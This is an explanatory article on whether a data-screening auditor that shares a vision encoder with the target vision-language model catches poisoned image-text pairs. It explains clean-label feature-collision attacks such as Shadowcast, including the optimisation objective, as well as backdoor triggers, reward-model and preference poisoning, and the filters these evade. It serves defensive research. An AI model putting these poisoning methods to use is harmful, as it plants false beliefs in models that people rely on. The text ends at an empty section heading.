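# Screening training data with a vision-language model that shares its vision encoder with the model being protected

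## Vision-language models, poisoned training pairs and auditors

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text, such as a caption, an answer to a question, or the total on a photographed receipt. Developers train these models on image-text pairs, often millions of them, and gather many from the web or from crowd workers. Anyone who can slip pairs into such a collection can try to teach the model something false, which security researchers call data poisoning.

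No team can check by hand whether millions of captions match their pictures, so developers use a model, which may itself be a vision-language model. The model that checks the data is called the auditor, and the model that will then learn from the data is called the target model.

The auditor and the target model usually each contain a vision encoder, the network that turns an image into lists of numbers a language model can use. Good encoders are expensive to train and free to download, so the two models may well contain the same one. Sharing an encoder could make screening worse, because an image altered to mislead the target model's encoder would mislead the auditor too. It could also make screening better, because the auditor receives each image in the same form the target model will learn from. Whether sharing helps or hurts depends heavily on the kind of poison.

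### From an image to an answer

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model made up of a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. Many later models keep this layout. LLaVA's successor, LLaVA-1.5, described in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a convenient example.

Suppose a driver photographs a lit warning light on the dashboard and asks what it means. The software scales the photo to 336 by 336 pixels and passes it to the encoder, ViT-L/14. This encoder belongs to CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders trained to give matching images and texts similar outputs. It divides the photo into 24 rows of 24 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and outputs one list of numbers per square, 576 lists in all, as *Imp* (2024) describes for LLaVA-1.5. These numbers are the image's features. Each list also carries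 information from elsewhere in the picture, because the encoder's layers mix the squares with one another.

The connector then converts the features into the language model's input format. In the first LLaVA, the connector was a single matrix W, which turned the features Z into the language model's input, H = W·Z. LLaVA-1.5 uses a small two-layer network instead. *OnceSelect* (2026), which fine-tunes this model, reports that each list goes in with 1,024 numbers and comes out with 4,096, the width of the language model's own word vectors. The language model receives the 576 converted lists in one sequence with the words of the driver's question and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

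The language model never receives the pixels. If two photographs gave exactly the same features, its input would be the same for both, and it would respond to both in the same way, however different they looked to a person.

Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. In the first, they trained only the connector, using about 595,000 image-caption pairs, so that it converted image features into inputs the language model could use. The second stage was visual instruction tuning, which is further training on examples that pair an image and an instruction with the desired reply. For the chatbot version, they used 158,000 such examples and trained both the connector and the language model to raise the probability of each token of the desired reply, given the image, the instruction and the tokens before it. They kept the encoder's weights frozen in both stages.

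That recipe is still in use. *OnceSelect* keeps ViT-L/14 frozen and trains only the connector and LoRA adapters, which are small add-on matrices inside the language model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) trains only a 50-million-parameter connector between a frozen 400-million-parameter encoder and a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model. But the same paper notes that builders of most current vision-language models update the encoder and the language model together. The Qwen Team, for example, trained the connector alone on 67 billion tokens, then unfroze everything and trained on roughly 2.1 trillion more (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025).

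An auditor can contain the same encoder as the finished target model only if the encoder stays frozen during training. If training changes the encoder, the final version does not exist yet when the data is screened, so the auditor can only contain an earlier one.

### Poisoned pairs

A poisoned pair is an image-text pair that an attacker adds to the training data to change the target model's behaviour in a chosen way. For example, in *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mistake a check-engine light for a low-fuel light. A driver who trusted such a model would refuel and keep driving.

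The crude way to poison training data is to mislabel it, which is often called dirty-label poisoning. For example, an attacker captions photos of check-engine lights "low fuel warning". A person who looks at the picture and caption together can spot the error.

Clean-label poison has a correct caption. For example, an attacker captions a photo of a low-fuel light as a low-fuel light, then changes the pixels very slightly so that the encoder gives the photo nearly the same features as a photo of a check-engine light, which is called a feature collision. A person still sees an ordinary picture with an accurate caption, but the language model receives only the features, so it learns to write "low fuel" when it gets the features of a check-engine light. Shadowcast is an attack of this type, and the poisoned model errs on users' ordinary, unaltered photos. In another Shadowcast task, the goal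 was to teach the model a false description longer than a label, by having it describe junk food as healthy.

The standard measure of a small pixel perturbation is the largest change to any colour value in the image. Software stores each pixel's colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and Xu and colleagues allowed no value to change by more than 8, so a value of 120 could end up anywhere from 112 to 128. When colours are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this limit is 8/255.

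A backdoor trigger is a pattern in the input that makes a poisoned model produce the attacker's chosen output. For example, if a model is trained on cat photos that have a small white sticker in one corner and are all captioned "dog", it may name cats correctly until a picture carries the sticker. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested almost the same trigger, a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of a 32 by 32 image. It also tested a Hello Kitty cartoon blended over whole pictures at 10% strength, and triggers that people can hardly see, such as a slight warping of the image. A backdoor attacker also has to get the pattern into the input the model receives after training, which Shadowcast does not require.

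Having a trigger and having a wrong caption are separate properties. All six backdoor attacks in the VDC experiments changed the label to a wrong one, so they count as mislabelled poison, but other attackers plant triggers in correctly labelled images. An auditor that compares pictures with captions can detect a poisoned pair only if the caption doesn't match the auditor's interpretation of the picture.

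### Three kinds of auditor

The auditor that needs the least compute is a threshold on the CLIP score. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a vector I, and its text encoder turns the caption into a vector T. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, I·T divided by the product of their lengths. Zhu and colleagues included such a filter as a baseline for VDC. They wrote each label as "a photo of" followed by the class name, computed the score with CLIP ViT-B/32, and removed every pair that scored below 0.2.

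A single score for a whole caption can miss a small error. *HMGIE* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group about cleaning image-caption data, gives the example of a short caption with "truck" where the picture shows an SUV. The wrong caption received nearly the same score as the correct one.

A captioner, by contrast, describes the picture without access to the supplied text, and a second step compares the description with that text. If the captioner leaves out what the supplied text is about, the comparison can't show whether the text matches the picture. Xu and colleagues met this problem while designing an attack. They wanted captions that called a nutritious meal healthy, but noted that a captioner might list the food without mentioning health, so they had a language model rewrite the captions. Developers also use captioners to replace text rather than check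 it. For Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team fine-tuned an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, to write fuller captions from each image and its original text.

The question-answering auditor prompts a vision-language model with questions about the picture and checks the answers against the supplied text. The simplest version uses one question. VQAScore, as the HMGIE paper describes it, inserts the caption into "Does this figure show {caption}?" and uses the model's confidence in "yes" as the score. Versatile Data Cleanser (VDC) uses several questions.

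### How VDC works

VDC first generates questions from the label alone, before any model processes the image. General questions, such as "Describe the image briefly," come from a fixed list. GPT-3.5, a language model without vision, generates questions specific to the label, to which the answer should be yes if the label is right. For "airplane," one question is whether the object was designed to fly. For "koala," one question is about round faces with large, fluffy ears and another is about eucalyptus leaves. Zhu and colleagues used two general questions per image for every dataset. They added four specific questions per image for CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small images in ten classes) and for a set of dog breeds, and six for a set with 100 classes.

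Next, a vision-language model answers the questions from the picture. The main experiments used InstructBLIP.

The last step checks whether the answers match the label. For the specific questions, a plain text search counts "yes" as a match and "no" as a mismatch. For the general questions, GPT-3.5 checks whether the description and the label refer to the same object, which makes this part of VDC a captioner-style check. A pair's score is the share of its questions with a matching answer, and VDC removes the pair if the score is below 0.5. With six questions, as on CIFAR-10, VDC keeps a pair if at least three answers match.

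Only the middle step uses the image. The questions and the final judgement are text processing, so two question-answering auditors with completely different language models could still miss the same poisoned images if they shared a vision encoder.

*InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023), however, used a different encoder from LLaVA's, a frozen network called ViT-g/14. A module called the Q-Former sits between this encoder and the language model. It uses a fixed set of learned query vectors to gather information from the encoder's output, and passes on one vector per query. The Q-Former also receives the text of the question, so what it extracts from a picture depends on what the user asks, whereas a LLaVA connector converts the picture in the same way for every question.

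In the published tests, VDC did not share an encoder with the model it protected, which was ResNet-18, a small image classifier trained from scratch on the cleaned data. VDC caught nearly all the mislabelled backdoor images, which is good evidence that it can detect mislabelled poison in labelled image collections. The tests don't show how well it would work if the auditor and the target model shared an encoder.

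VDC has two further limits. Zhu and colleagues state that it is unsuitable for clean-label backdoors, because the image and label match. It also suits short class labels better than full captions. For CIFAR-10, GPT-3.5 wrote four specific questions for each of the ten classes, and VDC reused these 40 questions for all 50,000 training images. Free-form captions have no fixed set of classes, so each caption would need its own questions. A long caption can also be wrong in only one detail. The HMGIE paper shows VDC accepting a caption that put a "barren airfield" in a picture of a grassy one, and another that misreported a word written on a trailer. VDC probably misses such errors partly because it removes a pair only when fewer than half the answers match, and a single false detail affects only one or two answers out of many. HMGIE breaks the caption into a graph of objects, attributes and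 relations, asks questions until it has covered the graph or reached a set depth, and accepts the pair only if every answer fits. Under this stricter rule, one mistake by the answering model is enough to discard a clean pair.

### Degrees of sharing

An auditor and a target model can share an encoder in several senses, the closest of which is having identical encoder weights. If both use an unmodified copy of one public encoder, they compute exactly the same features from the same input. This happens within model families. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), which compares the encoders of four families, reports that all three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 share one frozen encoder of about 400 million parameters. It is a SigLIP encoder, trained, like CLIP, to match images with texts. Because this encoder is frozen, *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) treats Gemma 3 as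 an example of a "pure" SigLIP encoder, in contrast to InternVL3, whose encoder changed during joint training with the language model.

A fine-tuned copy of an encoder starts from the public weights, which training then changes. Qwen3-VL's encoder started from official checkpoints of SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP. Kimi-VL, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, uses an encoder called MoonViT, which *VTCBench* (2025) reports was initialised from SigLIP's SO-400M version and trained further. How far a copy's weights move from the originals has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the shared starting point. Even two sizes of Qwen3-VL that start from the same SigLIP 2 checkpoint may end up with different encoder weights, because each size trained its own copy.

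Two models have less in common when their encoders are different checkpoints of one family. ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14 are both CLIP encoders, but they differ in size and in the width of the patches they divide an image into. The encoders of LLaVA and LLaVA-1.5 differ less. Both are ViT-L/14 models, but LLaVA's takes images 224 pixels wide and LLaVA-1.5's takes images 336 pixels wide.

Two encoders developed separately can also learn in similar ways. Qwen designed its own encoder for Qwen2.5-VL, but *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that the encoder's first round of training used a CLIP-style objective. The encoder shares no weights with CLIP, but it learned a similar task and may have trained on some of the same web images.

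Some models have no separate vision encoder to share. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 12-billion-parameter model that feeds raw 48-by-48-pixel patches into the language model through a single matrix, although most Gemma 4 sizes have a frozen vision encoder.

Models that share a vision encoder may still use different outputs from it. CLIP's ViT-L/14 produces one vector for the whole image and separate features for each square patch, as the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes. The CLIP score uses the whole-image vector, while LLaVA-style models use the patch features, which *OnceSelect* takes from the second-to-last layer. Qwen3-VL uses features from three depths of its encoder at once. *VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026), a small Spanish-language model for computer security, keeps all 729 SigLIP features per image without pooling, because a screenshot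 full of code has information across the whole frame.

Models that share an encoder can also differ in how they prepare the image. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), a Portuguese model, cuts each picture into tiles and encodes every tile along with a reduced copy of the whole. An attacker who matches one overall vector may therefore not have matched the features of every tile, and an alteration tuned to the whole picture may have a different effect once the picture is tiled. So a CLIP-score filter and a LLaVA model with the same ViT-L/14 could still disagree about a picture.

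### Who uses which encoder

Vision-language models commonly share a vision encoder because developers usually reuse existing components. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual practice as loading pretrained weights into the vision encoder and initializing only the connector from scratch. Developers also tend to choose from the same group of encoders. In a ranking of encoders for vision-language models in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), variants of SigLIP 2 took the top nine places.

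Auditors inherit their encoders in the same way. In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaVA-OneVision into an image-safety classifier for cleaning datasets. LLaVA-OneVision uses a SigLIP encoder (*Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations*, 2026). Some older safety classifiers, such as Q16, ran on CLIP. Among newer ones, GuardReasoner-VL and SafeQwen2.5-VL are based on Qwen2.5-VL, and SafeLLaVA is based on LLaVA (*GuardReasoner-Omni*, 2026).

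| System | Vision encoder | What happened to its weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General models** | | | |
| Gemma 3 (2025) | SigLIP, 0.4B parameters | Frozen, identical in all sizes | *On the Limits of Scale* |
| Qwen3-VL (2025) | SigLIP 2, Large or SO-400M | Trained further from public weights | *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* |
| InternVL3.5 (2025) | InternViT, 0.3B or 5.5B | Trained jointly with the language model | *On the Limits of Scale* |
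| Kimi-VL (2025) | MoonViT | Trained further from SigLIP SO-400M | *VTCBench* |
| Molmo 2 (2026) | SigLIP 2 SO-400M | Same configuration in both sizes | *On the Limits of Scale* |
| Gemma 4 (2026) | Vision Transformer, 150M or 550M; none in the 12B model | Frozen | *Gemma 4 Technical Report* |
| AMALIA-VL (2026) | SigLIP 2 SO-400M | Public checkpoint | *AMALIA-VL* |
| VectraYX-Vision-1B (2026) | SigLIP SO-400M | Frozen by default | *VectraYX-Vision-1B* |
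| **Data filters and safety classifiers** | | | |
| VDC (2023) | ViT-g/14, through InstructBLIP | Frozen | Dai and colleagues |
| LlavaGuard (2024) | SigLIP, through LLaVA-OneVision | Inherited from LLaVA-OneVision | *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* |
| Qwen2.5-VL as data filter for Qwen3-VL (2025) | Qwen's own Vision Transformer | CLIP-style start, then joint training | *A failure of Imagination* |
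| GuardReasoner-VL | The same, through Qwen2.5-VL | Inherited from Qwen2.5-VL | *GuardReasoner-Omni* |

Six of the eight general models start from SigLIP or SigLIP 2. The eight are examples rather than a survey, but they show how easily a screener and the model it protects can share an encoder unintentionally. A developer who screened images with LlavaGuard before training a model like VectraYX-Vision-1B would have SigLIP in both. They may even have the same version of SigLIP, since LLaVA-OneVision and VectraYX both take 729 features of 1,152 numbers each from an image or tile.

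LlavaGuard compares a picture with a written safety policy on subjects such as violence, nudity and self-harm. It does not check for poison, so a dashboard photo passes whatever its caption says.

The Qwen row records a real case of one vision-language model filtering another's training data. For the instruction-tuning stage of Qwen3-VL, the Qwen Team used Qwen2.5-VL to discard questions that could not readily be verified. Reward models derived from the same series then scored the answers, particularly for correct interpretation of the image. The purpose was to improve quality, not to defend against attackers. A shared brand name is a poor guide to whether two models share an encoder. Both models here came from one developer, but Qwen3-VL replaced the earlier custom encoder with SigLIP 2, as *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) records.

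Meta made its safety classifier Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout (removing parts of the model) and fine-tuning what remained. Anyone who fine-tunes Llama 4 Scout on collected images and screens those images with Llama Guard 4 is therefore using an auditor derived from the model it is meant to protect.

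## What an auditor sees through the target model's own encoder

An auditor that shares the target model's vision encoder makes the same mistakes about an altered image, which is the usual worry about sharing an encoder. But the auditor may still reject the poisoned pair. It judges whether the image and text belong together, and if it misreads the image, the text may no longer seem to match.

### What gets past a frozen encoder

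A short derivation from how LLaVA-style models work shows how much the auditor and the target model have in common. The result is not a published theorem.

F denotes the frozen encoder, x an image, t its text, and θ the weights that training changes, those of the connector and the language model. The language model receives F(x), not x, so the training loss for the pair has the form L(θ; F(x), t). Each training step adjusts θ using the gradient of this loss, which depends on x only through F(x).

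Suppose two different images, x and x′, have exactly the same features. If a developer swaps one for the other in the training data, the gradient at the first step doesn't change, so neither do the weights after that step. The same holds for every later step, so the developer ends up with the same model, given the same order of examples and the same random numbers.

Everything the target model learns from an image therefore passes through F(x), so an auditor that receives the same F(x) has all the visual information that can affect the target. Without the pixels, the auditor can't tell that somebody has disguised the image. But the disguise affects this target only by changing F(x), which the auditor has.

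In practice, an attacker makes the features of two images close but not identical. If the gradient changes smoothly with the features, the two images give nearly the same training step.

All of this concerns the information that reaches the auditor. A bad auditor can receive perfect features and still pass the pair.

### A photo of Biden with the features of Trump

One of the Shadowcast tasks was to make a model identify Donald Trump as Joe Biden. The attacker starts with a photo of Biden, x_d, and a photo of Trump, x_o, and looks for a poisoned image x_p that solves this problem:

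minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖∞ ≤ 8/255

The attacker minimises the distance between the features of the poisoned image and those of the Trump photo, while keeping every colour value within 8 steps of its value in the Biden photo. Software adjusts the pixels a little at a time to shrink the distance, and pulls back any value that leaves the permitted range. This took Xu and colleagues 86 seconds per image on one Nvidia A4000 graphics card. The attacker needs a copy of the encoder but not of the connector or the language model.

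LLaVA-1.5 captioned the Biden photo before it was altered, and GPT-3.5 rewrote the caption to mention Biden by name. The finished pair is a photo of Biden with a caption about Biden.

Xu and colleagues mixed such pairs into 3,500 clean image-description pairs and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on the mixture with its encoder frozen. They then showed the model 200 new, unaltered photos of Trump and asked who the person was. They counted the attack as successful when the answer named Biden and not Trump. With 30 poisoned pairs, less than 1% of the data, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time. With more than 50, it succeeded over 95% of the time on this task and over 80% on the warning-light task. The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on two general benchmarks, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the attack.

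A human reviewer passes these pairs because the image looks like Biden and the caption names Biden. An auditor whose encoder is unaffected by the alteration passes them for the same reason. An auditor with the target's own encoder, however, receives features close to those of a Trump photo, along with a caption that names Biden. For this auditor, the clean-label poison is effectively mislabelled, which makes it much easier to catch. A captioning model may describe Trump, and a question-answering model should answer "no" when asked whether the picture shows Joe Biden.

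The attack's success is evidence that the encoder gives the altered Biden photos features similar to those of Trump photos. The model learned from the altered Biden photos and then made errors on ordinary Trump photos, which could hardly happen if the two had very different features. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which develops a data filter, reports a more direct test that weakened the link between the two concepts in the Shadowcast poisons but kept the number of poisons the same. The attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at 0.2 of full strength, 55.0% at 0.55, and 97.2% at full strength. A reliable attack therefore needs a strong link.

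This does not quite prove that a clean model would name Trump when shown a poisoned image. A model trained on dozens of these images could learn a resemblance too slight for a clean model to mention when describing any one of them.

### A photo of Trump with the features of Biden

In the reverse case, an attacker takes a photo of Trump, captions it "Joe Biden", and alters the pixels so that the encoder gives it the features of a Biden photo. A person who checks the pair notices the wrong name at once, and an auditor with an unaffected encoder can notice it too. An auditor with the shared encoder receives the features of a Biden photo along with Biden's name, so it passes the pair.

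This auditor cannot detect the poison. But a target model with the same frozen encoder also receives Biden's features paired with Biden's name, and that association is true, so the target has little false information to learn.

| Pair | Picture | Text | Features in the shared encoder | Auditor with the shared encoder | Auditor with an unaffected encoder | Frozen target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
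| Plain mislabelling | Trump | Biden | Trump | Can reject | Can reject | Learns a false association |
| Feature collision | Biden | Biden | Trump | Can reject | Passes | Learns a false association |
| Reverse case | Trump | Biden | Biden | Passes | Can reject | Has little false to learn |

In each row, the auditor with the shared encoder can reject the pair if the pair would harm the frozen target, and passes it otherwise.

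The reverse case matters when somebody else uses the data. Suppose one developer screens a collection with one encoder and publishes it as clean, and another trains a model on it with a different encoder. If the alteration has no effect on the second encoder, that model receives Trump's features with Biden's name, which is ordinary mislabelled poison. The first developer could have the same problem after unfreezing the encoder, because its features may then drift away from the ones the attacker arranged. These conclusions come from the derivation, not from experiments, but they mean that a clean result from a shared-encoder auditor applies only to target models that use that encoder unchanged.

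### When the same encoder is not enough

The derivation no longer holds once training changes the encoder, as it does for most current models. The gradient for the encoder's weights depends on the pixels and on the intermediate results in each layer, so two images with the same final features can still produce different updates to the encoder. The derivation therefore holds exactly only for recipes like LLaVA-1.5's, which freeze the encoder, and for the early stage of other recipes, which trains only the connector. An auditor with the starting weights may still be useful for the later stages, depending on how far the encoder's weights move.

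A CLIP-score filter and LLaVA-1.5 use different outputs of the encoder, even when its weights are identical. The filter uses a single vector for the whole image, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch features. An attacker who matches the patch features probably shifts the whole-image vector as well, but Shadowcast's objective doesn't require it. The features also differ if the target model trains on random crops and the auditor checks only the full image. Shadowcast stayed effective when Xu and colleagues added random resizing and cropping to the training, and it worked better when they also used those operations to make the poison. An auditor should likewise copy the target's image preparation.

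A single similarity score may also miss the contradiction, as it missed the SUV captioned as a truck. If the caption describes Joe Biden in a dark suit at a podium, and the features match a photo of Trump dressed the same way, only the name is wrong. An auditor prompted to identify the person is more likely to catch the error.

The auditor's language model also has to distinguish true claims from false ones. In another Shadowcast task, the attacker wanted the model to describe children playing video games as doing something good for their physical health. Xu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, trained only on clean data, already did so for about half of the test images. An auditor made from that model could receive the features of a video game with a caption describing a healthy activity and find no mismatch. Checking concrete details would work better. The attacker's caption describes a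 real photo of some other activity, so an auditor that checks for details such as a ball or a running track might find neither in the features.

Some errors come from the encoder itself, which may give two visibly different things similar features even without an attack. No auditor that depends on that encoder can tell the two apart.

### Poison with nothing to contradict

Sharing helps against Shadowcast because the features disagree with the text. An attacker can avoid that disagreement by choosing a different goal.

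Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, attacked the training of image generators with feature collisions. Developers often train a generator against a reward model, which scores a picture by how much people would like it as a response to a prompt. The reward models in this study had a frozen CLIP or BLIP encoder and a small trained network on top. (BLIP is another family of models trained on images and text.)

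In one version of the attack, the prompt is for a picture of fruit, and the attacker submits two pictures for human annotators to compare. One is an attractive picture of fruit without strawberries, altered so that the encoder gives it the features of a picture with strawberries. The other is a worse picture of fruit. Annotators correctly choose the attractive one, and the reward model learns to score pictures with strawberries higher. With 2% of the data poisoned, the share of test comparisons in which the CLIP-based reward model scored strawberries higher rose from 55.5% to 100%. In another version, which targeted blood in pictures of traffic accidents, the share rose from 25.8% to 97.6%.

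An auditor with the same encoder would receive the features of strawberries and a prompt about fruit, which match. The derivation still holds, since the auditor has everything the reward model learns from, but no single pair is wrong. The harm comes from the repeated preference for strawberries, which an auditor that checks one pair at a time can't detect. Duan and colleagues also point out that developers' own filters for preference data select for a clear preference, good text and variety, none of which would count against these pairs.

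An attacker can also poison data without using collisions. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) poisoned direct preference optimisation, a late stage of training in which a model learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better than the other. Only the images were altered, and only slightly, while all the replies and markings were correct. The attack also made models identify Trump as Biden, and across tasks it succeeded up to 98% of the time with 2% of the data poisoned.

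These alterations work on the gradient. The attacker computes which change in the model's weights would make it label photos of Trump as "Biden", then alters the poisoned images until training on them pushes the weights in roughly that direction. This method doesn't require a photo of Biden to have the features of a photo of Trump. An auditor may therefore identify the person in the picture as Biden, find that this matches the text and pass the pair.

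The case for sharing the encoder is strongest for collision poison whose text contradicts the features its image produces, as in the Trump and Biden task. It is much weaker when the text matches those features, or when the poison was made by another method.

### Nightshade and the alignment filter

An older experiment with image generators shows what happens when the filter does not share the attacked encoder. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way for artists to poison their own pictures, to deter companies from training on them without permission. To attack the word "dog", the researchers altered correctly captioned photos of dogs so that the generator's image encoder gave them the features of cats. A generator trained on these pairs draws a cat when a user asks for a dog.

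Nightshade needed about 100 poisoned pairs per concept, compared with roughly 500 to 1,000 for plain mislabelling, in which the attacker captions pictures of cats as dogs.

The filter was an alignment model, which scores how well a text describes an image, like the CLIP score. Its settings allowed it to remove 10% of clean pairs by mistake. It caught 89% of the mislabelled pairs (recall), and 91% of the pairs it flagged were poison (precision). Against Nightshade, recall fell to 47% and precision to 63%. Removing the flagged pairs lowered the attack's success rate by less than 4%. The small drop makes sense, because with 300 poisoned pairs, a recall of 47% leaves 159, and the attack needs only about 100.

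Shan and colleagues attribute the failure to low transfer between the encoders. An alignment model learns to match pictures with text and probably concentrates on high-level content, while a generator's encoder learns to reconstruct pictures and may depend more on fine detail. The generator's encoder can therefore represent an altered picture of a dog as a cat while the alignment model still represents it as a dog. This case corresponds to the second row of the table above, with the alignment model as the unaffected auditor. Shan and colleagues suggest that a trainer might detect the poison better by customising an alignment model so that the alterations transfer to it. A developer who screens data for LLaVA-1.5 with an auditor based on the same ViT-L/14 already has such a model without customising it.

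They also tried replacing every caption with one written by BLIP, which lowered the attack's success rate by less than 6%. BLIP, like the alignment model, was largely unaffected by the alterations, so it often captioned an altered dog picture with "dog" or something related. That restored the attacker's original pairing of a dog caption with an image that had cat features in the generator's encoder.

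A captioner that shared the attacked encoder would probably have written "cat". The new caption would look wrong to a person, but it would match the features, so the generator would learn a true association from it. By the same reasoning, recaptioning with the target's own frozen encoder could defeat Shadowcast without removing any images. It would not stop the strawberry attack, because the caption was not the problem there.

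Two of the paper's other defences suggest that a filter can have the right features and still miss most of the poison. One filter removed the pairs on which a clean, pretrained generator had the highest training loss. A generator that can already draw dogs should have a high loss when the word "dog" comes with the features of a cat. The filter caught 47% of the poison, no more than the alignment model did, again with 10% of clean pairs removed by mistake, because many clean pairs from the web also have a high loss. Another filter looked for outliers among the training gradients and caught less than 32% at the same false positive rate. Both filters had the relevant information if these generators contained the encoder that the attack had targeted, as the set-up suggests.

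The noise may be less of a problem for vision-language models, because developers fine-tune them on much smaller and cleaner collections than a web crawl. A mismatch between features and text should therefore stand out more. An auditor that can be prompted to name who or what is in the picture also provides a more specific test than a high loss.

Counting words didn't reveal the poisoning either. Shan and colleagues found that their poison changed the frequency of most concepts by less than 30%, while two random samples of 500,000 clean pairs differed by more than that for 19.2% of concepts.

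### The same filters on Shadowcast

Li and colleagues tested several filters on 19 attacks, including Shadowcast. The filters included their own TraceGuard, a CLIP-score threshold, and VDC, the question-answering auditor. The table shows selected results, rounded, with recall first and the false positive rate second.

| Attack | Kind of poison | CLIP score | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
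| Patch Backdoor | Mislabelled, with a trigger | 97% / 5% | 98% / 31% | 100% / 5% |
| Targeted Poisoning | Mislabelled | 100% / 5% | 32% / 31% | 100% / 5% |
| MM-Poison | Mislabelled | 100% / 5% | 99% / 10% | 100% / 5% |
| Shadowcast | Feature collision | 0% / 5% | 14% / 23% | 100% / 7% |
| MP-Nav | Plausible pairs linking two concepts | 0% / 5% | 0% / 23% | 100% / 4% |
| Mean of all 19 attacks | Mixed | 37% / 5% | 47% / 23% | 98% / 5% |

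The CLIP score caught nearly all of the mislabelled poison in these three attacks and none of the Shadowcast poison, an even sharper contrast than in the Nightshade tests. On Shadowcast, VDC removed 14% of the poisoned pairs but 23% of the clean ones, so screening raised the proportion of poison in the data. On Targeted Poisoning, it removed about the same share of poisoned pairs as clean ones, as random removal would.

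Whether the Shadowcast row is evidence that sharing an encoder blinds the auditor depends on which encoders the filters used. Li and colleagues do not name the encoders of the CLIP-score filter, VDC or the Shadowcast target, but they state that they followed the official implementations or published settings. If so, the target was probably LLaVA-1.5 with ViT-L/14, and VDC probably used InstructBLIP with ViT-g/14. VDC would then have failed because an auditor with a different encoder let a feature collision through, as the derivation predicts.

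The CLIP-score result is harder to interpret because it is unclear which CLIP checkpoint the filter used, possibly ViT-L/14 or another such as the ViT-B/32 in the original VDC experiments. In a separate measurement, the typical Shadowcast pair scored somewhat worse than the typical clean pair, by about half the interquartile range of the clean scores. But a threshold that removed 5% of clean pairs caught only 2% of the poison. The alteration apparently left some trace in the CLIP features, but a single similarity score was too coarse to separate poisoned pairs from clean ones.

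Testing a vision-language auditor that has the target's exact encoder on feature-collision poison would settle whether sharing the encoder helps, but none of these papers does so. Such a test may exist elsewhere, and it would need few resources. A researcher could make Shadowcast images against ViT-L/14, ask an unmodified LLaVA-1.5 who is in each one, and compare the answers with the captions. The same questions about clean photos would give the false positive rate. Xu and colleagues had everything needed for this test, but they used LLaVA-1.5 to caption the Biden photos before altering them, and they tested no defences. Until someone reports the result, the claim that sharing helps against collisions rests on the derivation, the success of the attacks, and the failure of filters that probably had other encoders.

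### How TraceGuard finds the poison

TraceGuard caught all of the Shadowcast poison by comparing each pair with the rest of the collection instead of judging it alone. It used CLIP ViT-B/32, which is probably not the encoder that the attack targeted.

The reasoning behind it starts from what an attack needs. A few dozen poisoned pairs have to outweigh thousands of clean ones, so they must all push the model the same way. Li and colleagues make this precise for a single linear layer. Let h_i be the layer's input for pair i, and let δ_i be the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. The training gradient for the layer is then g_i = δ_i h_iᵀ, and the overlap between the gradients of two pairs is a product:

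⟨g_i, g_j⟩ = ⟨h_i, h_j⟩ · ⟨δ_i, δ_j⟩

Two poisoned pairs reinforce each other when their inputs are similar and they push the model's output in a similar direction. An attacker who makes the pairs look unrelated loses some of this reinforcement. The defender can't compute the pairs' gradients without training the model, so TraceGuard uses six substitutes computed from public encoders.

Four of the measures compare neighbourhoods. For each image-text pair, the software finds the 10 pairs with the most similar images and the 10 with the most similar texts. In clean data, pairs with similar images tend to have similar texts. A Shadowcast pair breaks this pattern if its image lies among photos of one person and its text among captions about another. One measure records how similar the texts of the image neighbours are, and a second records how similar the images of the text neighbours are. A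 third records how much similarity is lost from one medium to the other.

The fourth, Neighbor Disagreement, did best on Shadowcast. Let P_x be the matrix of steps from each pair to its image neighbours and P_y the matrix of steps to its text neighbours. The software takes an image step and then a text step, takes the same steps in the opposite order, and measures how far apart the results are:

D(i) = ‖(P_x P_y)_i − (P_y P_x)_i‖₂

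The subscript i denotes the row for pair i. With the threshold set to remove 5% of clean pairs, this measure alone caught 90% of the Shadowcast poison.

The remaining two measures deal with wording. One finds the most common short phrase in each text and records how often it occurs in the whole collection. The other deletes phrases one at a time and checks whether the text then fits better with the texts of similar images.

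TraceGuard combines the six measures into five rankings and counts how many of them place a given pair in the top 10%. It looks for a group of pairs with high counts, then adjusts the group using an uncommon phrase that its members share or a sharp drop in one of the measures. The size of the final group determines how much data TraceGuard removes, so the developer doesn't need to know how much poison there is.

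On Shadowcast, filtering cut the attack's success rate from 97.17% to 0.17%. The model's score on the clean version of the task also fell, from 90.17% to 72.00%. When Li and colleagues removed only the poison, the score was 69.67%, so wrongly removed clean pairs were not the main cause of the drop.

TraceGuard removed 5% to 10% of the pairs from collections without any poison, and 20% when the collection mixed several sources. It can also miss small attacks. Li and colleagues tested it on BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack on CLIP-style models, at four poisoning rates below 5%. It caught none of the poison at any of these rates, though it removed 10% of the data each time. Its results also varied widely when they replaced its encoder.

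### What hiding costs the attacker

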